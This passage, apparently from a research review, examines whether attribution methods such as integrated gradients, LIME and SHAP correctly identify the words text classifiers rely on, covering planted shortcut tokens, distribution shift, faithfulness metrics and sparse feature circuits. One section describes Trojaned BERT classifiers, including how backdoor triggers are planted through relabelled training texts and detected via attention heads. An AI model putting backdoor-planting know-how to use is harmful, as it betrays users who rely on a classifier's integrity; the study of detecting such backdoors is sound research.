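When the informative articles were in the second half, the look-alikes' share of the attention was about three times their share of the words, and they got slightly more attention than the informative articles. The results also varied widely between runs. With the informative articles in the first half, one classifier put all its attention on them, but this did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

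They also tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some words from the review and a classifier makes its prediction from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, the selectors picked mostly articles, as they should have. One model instead tended to pick the first few words of each review, but its selection still included some articles.

When the reviews contained look-alikes, the models again selected almost only articles, including some of the look-alikes. A selector trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards selections that lead to good predictions, made this mistake more often than one trained by ordinary gradients. Zhou and colleagues consider selecting look-alikes especially misleading, because a reader would assume that those words had influenced the prediction.

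The classifier's decisions could not have depended much on the look-alikes, because accuracy stayed above 97% even though the look-alikes disagreed with the label in about half of the reviews. Selecting them was therefore close to a false positive, although they might still have slightly affected the classifier's score. The structure of a rationale model guarantees that unselected words have no direct effect on the classifier, but some selected words may have no effect either.

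### Explaining a classifier that never learned the planted word

The tests by Bastings and colleagues mostly measure misses. When another word, such as "terrible", takes a planted token's place among the top scores, it is not necessarily a false alarm, because the classifier may respond to that word too. The researchers could have measured false alarms for the planted token by computing maps for their control classifiers on the same texts, but they report only those classifiers' accuracy.

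In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared BERT classifiers that contained a Trojan with clean ones. A Trojan, or backdoor, is a shortcut that an attacker plants by inserting a trigger into some training texts and changing their labels. The triggers in this study were neutral words such as "entirely", phrases or single characters. The team trained 450 classifiers of each kind on IMDB reviews and fewer on three other collections of reviews. They then examined both kinds on texts that contained a trigger.

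BERT has many attention heads, each with its own weights between tokens. Lyu and colleagues looked for heads that focused on one token in an ordinary text but switched to the trigger once it was inserted. They found at least one such head in 74% to 93% of the Trojaned classifiers and in 0% to 28% of the clean ones, depending on the dataset and the kind of token the head had focused on before.

They also measured how much the attention in these heads affected the output, by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. The average attribution to the trigger was 0.05 to 0.27 in Trojaned classifiers and 0.00 to 0.02 in clean ones. This is a much clearer separation than the X-ray maps gave for hospital tags, although the two studies used different measures. The averages cover all the clean classifiers, most of which had no head that switched to the trigger,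 so the attribution may have been higher in the few that had one.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) compared two words within the same classifier in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify short extracts from film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training extracts and another's only in negative ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the training data, but inserting the name linked to the opposite label into a test extract reduced accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

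They computed attributions for each of 1,000 positive extracts, once with the negative actor's name and once with a random name. A good method should score the actor's name higher, since the classifier had learned no link between the random name and a label. LIME separated the two names better than integrated gradients did at every frequency they tested.

Their own method, head-based token attribution, separated them about as well as LIME, with a wider gap between the scores. It selects the attention heads that push the output most strongly towards one label. In each head, it multiplies the attention to a token by how much the token's information favours "positive" over "negative", then adds up the results. When the researchers switched off the selected heads, the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong actor shrank from 30 points to 6, which confirms that these heads were responsible for much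 of the shortcut's effect.

The comparison tests whether a method can rank a name the classifier uses above one it does not. A method could highlight every name, including unused ones, and still pass if it highlighted the shortcut names more strongly. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that their method might highlight a final full stop if the model stores information about the whole sentence at that position.

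In both studies, the unused word was unrelated to the label in the training data of the classifier being explained. The results are therefore evidence about false alarms in general, but not about words that predict the label in the training data but are ignored by the classifier.

### Larger language models

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024). The BERT classifiers that Bastings and colleagues used had about 110 million. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues planted one decisive example in the prompt, rather than a word in the training data. For instance, a prompt might show that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be either to add two letters or to double the number of letters. A further example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows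 that the rule is to add two.

For each question the model had answered correctly, the researchers added up the scores of the tokens in each example and checked whether the decisive example was among the top two. Erasing one example at a time generally worked best, but the task made this almost certain, because the rule is ambiguous without the decisive example. Among the other methods, the size of the gradient often beat integrated gradients and attention weights, as the L2 norm had on BERT. Integrated gradients might have done better with a different baseline, since the researchers used zeros, which had been a poor choice for BERT.

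Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, and no method was reliable across all the tasks and models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up a letter in the prompt and copy the number next to it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that when a model writes its answer one token at a time, the attribution has to cover every step, and noise can build up from one step to the next.

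In *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a score that combines gradients with attention highlighted a planted nonsense word in BERT classifiers trained to respond to it. This is evidence about whether attribution misses words a classifier uses. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six larger language models by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the model's support for its answer falls. It uses only seven prompts, and deleting words has the usual problem of creating unnatural inputs.

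*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several existing methods did well on questions whose answer depended on one short passage, but only the paper's own method also did well on IMDB reviews, where many words can contribute to the sentiment. A planted token, like the short passage, puts the evidence in one place, so a method that finds it may still do badly when the evidence is spread over a whole review.

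## Text that changes after training

A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may later have to sort restaurant reviews. Researchers call this difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. The classifier stays the same, but the new texts may contain words that occur mostly with one label and were absent from its training data. If a heatmap highlights one of these words, the heatmap may be wrong, or the word may affect the output.

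### A feature added only at test time

Tan and colleagues tested whether attribution methods highlight a feature merely because it correlates with the model's output. They call this failure explanatory inversion, because the explanation justifies the output after the fact instead of showing how the input led to it. To test for it, they trained models on clean data and added such a feature only to the test data.

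For text, the team trained TinyBERT, a small version of BERT, to give a sentence the label 1 if it contained "apple" or "banana". They then inserted an irrelevant word, such as "peach", into about 95% of the test sentences with that label. For images, they trained a network to tell circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the top left corner of every test picture of a square. For tables of numbers, two of six features determined the target, and the team replaced one of the other four with 0.8 times the target plus noise.

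They measured the attributions with two scores. Reliance on outputs, R, comes from changing one feature at a time. Each change moves the model's output by ΔM and the feature's attribution by Δa, and R is the average correlation between the two:

R = average of corr(Δaⱼ, ΔMⱼ)

Faithfulness, F, is the average effect of removing a feature, weighted by the feature's attribution:

F = Σ aⱼ |f(x) − f(x₋ⱼ)| / Σ |aⱼ|

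The inversion score combines them, with 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst:

inversion score = √( [R² + (1 − F)²] / 2 )

The table gives the scores in per cent before and after the team added the feature. The last column gives the rise in the inversion score when they also applied a repair.

| Data and method | R | F | Inversion score | Rise | Rise with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SHAP | 17.4 → 32.0 | 36.8 → 17.1 | 46.4 → 62.8 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
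| Images, LIME | 19.5 → 35.5 | 26.5 → 19.7 | 53.8 → 62.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Images, integrated gradients | 11.3 → 19.3 | 38.8 → 25.6 | 44.0 → 54.4 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Images, occlusion | 21.6 → 29.5 | 39.3 → 22.8 | 45.6 → 58.4 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Text, SHAP | 7.4 → 46.0 | 14.2 → 11.0 | 60.9 → 70.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Text, LIME | 3.2 → 5.4 | 18.0 → 17.5 | 58.0 → 58.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Text, integrated gradients | 8.9 → 20.1 | 12.4 → 5.9 | 62.3 → 68.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

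The score rose for every method, though LIME's barely changed on text.

The repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, shifts each feature slightly three times, in ways meant to leave the prediction unchanged, and recomputes the attribution each time. If δⱼ is the average change in the attribution, the corrected value is

aⱼ / (1 + λδⱼ)

with λ = 0.1. The repair reduced the rise by an average of 0.95 percentage points for tables, 2.19 for images and 2.39 for text. The average of these three figures is the 1.8% improvement that Tan and colleagues report. For LIME, the repair made the rise larger on both images and text.

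The formula also limits what the repair can do. An attribution that changes by 1 on average loses only 9% of its value, and a false alarm that stays constant loses nothing. The formula contains only the change in the attribution, so a feature's small effect on the output does not reduce its attribution. This contradicts a theorem stated by Tan and colleagues, that the attribution for a spurious feature goes to zero if the feature barely affects the output.

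### Did the models ignore the added feature?

Attribution to "peach" is a false positive only if the classifier ignores the word. Tan and colleagues say that the predictions are unaffected by design, but they report no check of this. Training on this task neither rewarded nor penalized the use of "peach". However, TinyBERT was pretrained on ordinary text, where names of fruit occur in similar contexts, so a classifier trained to detect "apple" and "banana" may also respond to "peach". The predicted label would remain 1 because the sentence already contains one of the other fruits, but its score could rise. Inserting "peach" into sentences with the label 0 would have tested this.

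In the experiment with tables, the network must have responded to the irrelevant feature, because all four methods gave it more credit after the change, including occlusion, which measures the effect of removing a feature. The experiment looks safer than it is because the feature varied at random during training, so the network could learn to ignore it.

In a further experiment, the target was just the sum of two features plus noise. The added feature again correlated with the output, but the inversion score stayed below 2% for every model and method. If the methods credited every feature that correlates with the output, they should have credited the added feature here too. It seems more likely that the more complicated models responded to unfamiliar values of the added feature.

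### What the inversion score rewards

The reliance score also has a problem, because a faithful attribution should change when a feature's effect on the output changes. In a linear model with weights wⱼ, where the attribution of feature xⱼ is wⱼxⱼ, raising xⱼ by 1 raises both the output and the attribution by wⱼ, so the correlation is 1 for every feature the model uses. Even with perfect faithfulness, the inversion score would then be √½, or about 0.71, for an attribution that describes the model exactly.

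Shapley values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with different outputs must have different Shapley values, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves. The paper also describes a case where the attributions change for good reason even though the distribution of outputs stays the same. The model adds two features, one usually between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and the ranges later swap. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, treat any change in the attributions after they add a feature as a sign of inversion.

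In their proofs, Tan and colleagues define R differently, as 1 minus the average correlation, so a lower R means the attributions follow the output more closely. This definition fits their linear experiment, where R was 0 for every model. But if they also used it for the table above, the jump in SHAP's R from 7.4 to 46.0 on text means the attributions followed the output less closely after they added "peach", which is the opposite of what they describe as inversion.

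The faithfulness score F is easier to interpret, though it depends on the model as well as the attribution. Suppose removing "apple" lowers the output by 0.8 and removing "peach" changes nothing. An attribution that gives all the credit to "apple" has F = 0.8, and one that divides it equally between the two words has F = 0.4, so crediting the unused word lowers the score, as it should. But if the classifier responds to either fruit, removing one may barely change the output, and F is then close to zero for every attribution. A fall in F can therefore mean either that the method credited a word the classifier does not use or that the classifier used the added word.

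### Scores that rise in a new domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used ordinary reviews without planted features. They trained BERT classifiers on six collections: film reviews from SST and IMDB, Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own collection and two others, which makes 12 pairings of a classifier with a new domain.

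They measured faithfulness by scaled versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Write p(x) for the classifier's confidence in its prediction given the whole text, p(R) for its confidence given only the highlighted words, p(x∖R) for its confidence without them, and p(∅) for its confidence given a blank input. As long as removing words lowers the confidence, the two measures are

sufficiency = [ p(R) − p(∅) ] / [ p(x) − p(∅) ]

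comprehensiveness = [ p(x) − p(x∖R) ] / [ p(x) − p(∅) ]

Higher values are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For example, if the confidence is 0.9 with the whole text, 0.8 with only the highlighted words, 0.7 without them and 0.5 with a blank input, the sufficiency is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75 and the comprehensiveness is (0.9 − 0.7)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each measure over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

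Many of the scores rose in a new domain, although they were expected to fall. For randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness also rose in 10 of the 12 new combinations, while sufficiency rose in only 4. The table shows comprehensiveness for three of the classifiers. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random words | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients ÷ random | Scaled attention |
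|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.37 | 0.39 |
| SST | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| SST | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.46 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.34 |

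The raw score of integrated gradients rose in five of these six new combinations, but its advantage over random words shrank in all six. Someone who compared only the raw scores would wrongly conclude that the maps had become more faithful. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend comparing every method with random words and trusting it in a new domain only if it does better. Scaled attention passed this test in every combination, but other methods sometimes failed. For example, when the classifier trained on musical instrument reviews was applied to pantry reviews, random words had a higher comprehensiveness (0.27) than plain attention (0.22).

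Part of the rise may come from the formula. Suppose removing some words lowers the confidence by 0.1, and the confidence for a blank input is 0.5. The comprehensiveness is 0.25 if the classifier was 90% confident in the whole text, but 0.33 if it was only 80% confident. A classifier that is less confident in a new domain can get a higher score for the same drop in confidence.

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on later text in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*. For example, they trained a news classifier on articles from 2004 to 2006 and tested it on articles from 2007 and early 2008. They divided every score by the score for random words. Some methods became more faithful on later text and others less, and the changes did not consistently follow the classifiers' accuracy. In fraud detection, Ozechi (2026) found in *Does Explainability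 Survive Data Drift?* that explanations from an older model were less faithful to a retrained model than new explanations were.

Both teams working on text also trained new classifiers on only the highlighted words. If those words are sufficient, the new classifier should do well. But when Chrysostomou and Aletras trained on Yelp and tested on SST, scaled attention had the highest sufficiency, yet its words produced the worst new classifier. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.3, compared with 67.2 to 69.8 for the other methods. Zhao and colleagues found similar conflicts and concluded that sufficiency does not reliably measure faithfulness, even on text from the same period as the training data. As in other retraining tests, a new classifier's performance can't show whether the highlighted words were sufficient for the original classifier.

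### Deleting words makes the text unfamiliar

Both measures depend on texts with missing words, which are unlike the texts a classifier learned from. To measure how much the removal method matters, Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from each text in five ways and compared the classifiers' accuracy. On SST2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when they replaced the words' embeddings with zeros than when they replaced the words with the mask token. Since the same words were missing both times, the difference must come from how the classifiers responded to the replacement.

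When Hase and colleagues included texts with missing words in the training, this difference between replacements almost disappeared, and comprehensiveness fell. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they tried many random selections of words for each text and kept the best. Average comprehensiveness was 55.78 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.62 for those trained on texts with missing words. They explain that an unfamiliar input can more easily push an ordinary classifier's confidence towards 0 or 1, whether or not the missing words mattered.

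The same effect may explain why random words scored higher in new domains. A restaurant review already differs from the film reviews a classifier was trained on, and deleting words makes it differ more. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test this explanation. Comparing each method with random words corrects for only part of the effect, because deleting a sentence's main verb and adjectives may make the text more unusual than deleting words at random.

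### Replacing words with fluent text

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) replace the highlighted words instead of deleting them. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they hide the 10% of tokens it scores highest and use the editor to fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. The edited text is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input meant to get a different prediction. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they hide another 10%, up to half of the text. The fewer tokens they have to replace to change the prediction, the more faithful they consider the method.

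The experiment used two versions of Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. One had extra training on each classification task, and the other was trained to follow instructions in general. An edited sentence counted as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of edited SST2 sentences that were unfamiliar for three attribution methods.

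| What happened to the highlighted words | Task-trained version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by one of three editors | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced by the mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Replaced by the unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Hidden from the attention heads | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

The editors clearly solve much of the problem for the general version. The low figures for the task-trained version need more caution, because a sentence full of mask tokens isn't normal English, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that training on one task makes a model less sensitive to odd text.

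With one of the editors, selecting tokens by gradient size required 33.5% of them on average for the task-trained version on SST2, compared with 44.6% for random selection and 45.7% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients again used a baseline of zeros and only five steps along the path. For the general version, the best method required 40.8% and random selection 44.8%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the general version.

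Fluent replacements have another weakness, which is that the editor adds new evidence when it removes the old. Suppose a classifier ignores "film" in a positive review, but an attribution method highlights it. If the editor replaces "film" with "disaster", the prediction may change, and the test would then wrongly count the highlight as correct. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may also change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that counterfactuals may also be unnatural inputs, and that altered text may cause a language model to refuse the task.

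### Two kinds of removal, two verdicts

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the evaluation of an attribution method depends on how words are removed. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, news topics and sentence pairs. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They did the same with 50 random selections of tokens. A method's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

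On sentence pairs, one Llama model's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's was about 83% with either method. On long film reviews, the same model's attention weights had a higher win rate with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing its words does.

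With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as worse than random, though 16 of the 18 were between 40% and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both kinds of removal and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the method. Agreement is better evidence, but both kinds can produce strange text. In their example, replacement turns a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an".

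*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies another source of unfair comparisons between attribution methods. Some tests remove more information from words with higher scores, so the total amount removed depends on how a method spreads its scores. The paper proposes correcting sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the expected information loss.

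### Choosing a model for a new domain

Attributions may still help a team choose between models. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which of two models would do better in a new domain, using only ten labelled examples from it. Besides comparing the models' accuracy on those examples, they measured how much credit SHAP gave to words connected with a known shortcut.

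In one test, models had to recognise whether two sentences meant the same thing. The new examples included pairs such as a question asking why a good person becomes bad and the same question with "good" and "bad" swapped. A model that only checks for shared words will fail on these. Choosing between models by their average attribution to the swapped words identified the better one 91.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% when choosing by accuracy on the ten examples. In two tests on whether one sentence follows from another, the best attribution measures were right 91.3% and 87.1% of the time, compared with 90.6% and 81.6% for accuracy.

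These gains depended on knowing what had changed in the new domain. On the pairs with swapped words, four attribution measures that were more general were right only 57% to 74% of the time, much less often than accuracy was. A team that doesn't know which shortcut to expect would do better to label ten examples and count the errors.

The models in these tests shared an architecture and differed mainly in how many examples from the new domain they were trained on. When Singhal and colleagues compared different architectures, the same measure identified the better model 99.6% of the time for some pairs and never for others. The measure clearly differed between the models, but the difference did not reliably indicate which one would perform better on the new text.

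## Text classifiers trained on skewed data: sentence pairs, online comments and biographies

MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier labels each pair as entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the two conflict, or neutral otherwise. In a sample with equal numbers of each label, 72% of the pairs with "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis were contradictions. Yet edits that removed this pattern had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, a language model with nearly the same design as BERT.

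Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, obtained this result by automatically searching for patterns that correlate with a label, then testing whether classifiers use them. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each.

### From a correlation to an edit

GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such line returns true if the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code, and GPT-4o rewrote lines that did not match their descriptions. From 5,000 pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the researchers discarded duplicates and faulty code.

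They measured how strongly each pattern goes with a label by its odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the label with the pattern / odds of the label without it

Of the sentence pairs with one pattern, 83% were contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. About a third of the other pairs were contradictions, or odds of about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio was about 10. To pass, a pattern needed a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 1.5 in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten of the patterns that passed.

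Next they looked at pairs that had a pattern but not its usual label. For all ten patterns, both classifiers predicted that pattern's usual label more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern. This is still only a correlation between the pattern and the output.

To test for use, GPT-4o rewrote pairs so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer. A person who inspected 50 of the accepted MNLI edits judged that 45 had kept the label. The effect on one pair is

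Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

### Ten patterns in sentence pairs

The p-values in the table come from one training run of each classifier.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Average shift (points) | p, BERT | p, RoBERTa |
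|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Over 40% of all the words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | <0.001 | 0.008 |
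| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | 0.003 | 0.911 |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | 0.007 | 0.173 |
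| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | 0.113 | 0.140 |

By the researchers' rule, BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa used six in all three training runs. For the three patterns that only BERT used, the shifts appear to be specific to BERT, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee use. The principle is right, but this row supports it only weakly. The shift of 7.4 points is almost as large as the 7.9 points for negation words, which count as used. The main difference is that they had 421 edited pairs for negation words and only 27 for this pattern. They calculate that, with so few pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of this size, so BERT may well use the pattern.

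RoBERTa's result for "no" and "none" after "is" or "was" is better evidence. The p-value of 0.911 comes from 78 pairs, and the same edits did affect BERT. But every pair with this pattern also has a negation word in the hypothesis, and RoBERTa did respond when edits removed negation words in general, so it may react to "not" while ignoring "no".

The edits may also have left some negation in place. In one published example, GPT-4o changed a hypothesis in which "no one knows" a building style to one in which temples "cannot" use the style because it is "unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". If RoBERTa responds to negation in any wording, such an edit would hide the effect of negation.

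A drop in probability is not conclusive either. The edited pairs came from the training data, so a classifier might be less confident about any rewritten version. Rewriting the pairs without removing the pattern would have measured this effect. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison by moving random patches as well as X-ray markers. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

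Sorting features into used and unused also leaves out how much a classifier relies on them. By this test, both BERT and RoBERTa used shared words. But on HANS, a test set with sentence pairs that share words although the premise does not imply the hypothesis, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested patterns and did not compute attribution maps. A follow-up study could compute maps for both classifiers on the 78 pairs and compare the credit given to "no" and "none". If a method gave these words as much credit in RoBERTa as in BERT, and further edits confirmed that RoBERTa ignores them, that would suggest a false alarm. Other patterns in the table would be hard to test this way. For example, no single word is responsible for the length of a hypothesis, so a correct map has nothing obvious to highlight.

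### Toxic comments

The same search on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, also produced ten patterns. Six contained names of religious, ethnic or other groups, which often appear in toxic comments because the comments attack those groups. The others included insults such as "idiot", frequent use of "you", and interjections.

All ten patterns affected both classifiers' predictions, and the shifts were much larger than on MNLI. In one training run of BERT, the probability of "toxic" fell by 24 points when the edits removed interjections, by 52 points when they removed a list of ethnic and religious names, and by 67 points when they removed insults. Some of these shifts may be inflated because an edit can remove two patterns at once. For example, if a comment addresses "you" and also contains an insult, an edit that removes both makes "you" look more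 important than it is. When the edits had to remove one pattern and keep the others, nine of the ten still had a statistically significant effect on BERT. The exception was interjections (p = 0.068).

CivilComments therefore provides no clear case of a pattern that correlates with the label but has no effect. Its patterns do matter for accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to build balanced groups of comments and retrained BERT's last layer on those groups. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight groups of people. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

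### Why no sentiment pattern had an effect

Film reviews gave the opposite result. The search found ten patterns each in SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". The average odds ratio was about 5 in both datasets. Thirteen patterns occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none had a significant effect. The average shifts were 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

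BERT may still rely on sentiment words. Suppose a review contains the sentence "The acting was terrible". The edit has to remove "terrible" and keep the review negative, so the sentence might become "The acting made me want to leave". A classifier that detects the negative opinion in both versions will give them similar scores, even if it relied on "terrible" in the original. The test shows only that BERT did not need the removed words when the new text expressed the same opinion.

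Ravuru and Srivastava give two explanations for the patterns. They describe them as correlations "that models have learned to ignore", but they also explain that sentiment words go with the label because they express what the task measures. Only the second explanation fits the design of the test, and another of their experiments also counts against the first. When they erased the directions in BERT's internal activations that correspond to these patterns, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing whole directions removes more than a few words, but a classifier that did not use this information should not have lost so much accuracy.

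An attribution map that highlights "terrible" may therefore be correct even though the pattern failed the test. Anyone who used these 13 results to grade maps would count correct highlights as false positives.

### Nurses, professors and gender

Attribution methods can also score a network's internal features instead of the words in its input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to remove a shortcut from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, which came from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and there was no way to tell from the training data which of the two the classifier was meant to learn. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

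The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Individual units in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text. Only a few strengths are above zero for any one text. The term b is the same for all texts, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not capture, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

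The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when its strength is set to zero:

effectᵢ = loss(fᵢ = 0) − loss(original)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated these effects with a version of integrated gradients. The baseline is zero, and the path has ten steps from there to the feature's actual strength:

effectᵢ ≈ −fᵢ × average of ∂loss/∂fᵢ along the path

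This selected 67 features. Marks and colleagues then read the texts that activated each feature most and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that make words associated with women more likely, and set those 55 to zero. They did this without any more labelled biographies.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
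|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the help of gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. The ideal value is 50%. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

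The fall in gender accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0% confirms that the removed features together accounted for most of the shortcut, so the original attributions to them were largely correct. But the table can't show whether all 55 features mattered. If the method had wrongly credited ten of them, removing those ten would not have affected the accuracy.

The experiment gives better evidence about whether attribution missed important gender features. Marks and colleagues retrained the edited classifier on the original biographies, where gender still predicted every label. The classifier could have learned to use any missed features again, but its gender accuracy after retraining was only 52.0%.

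Attribution alone did not identify the shortcut, since the list of 67 features contained both relevant and irrelevant ones. A person had to sort them, which was possible because the features were interpretable. The researchers tried the same procedure with individual units of the network but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

### Later tests on the biographies

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of this experiment and extends it to Amazon reviews. The test scores the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

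score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

The figures from Marks and colleagues would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. In the automated version described in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a simple classifier learns to predict gender, and attribution selects the features that contribute most to its answers. This version is quick to repeat, but it requires gender labels and can't show whether a person who did not suspect gender would have found the shortcut.

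The method also seems to work on larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Its own way of choosing features matched or slightly exceeded the original method's accuracy on profession, kept accuracy on gender near 50%, and needed fewer features and less time.

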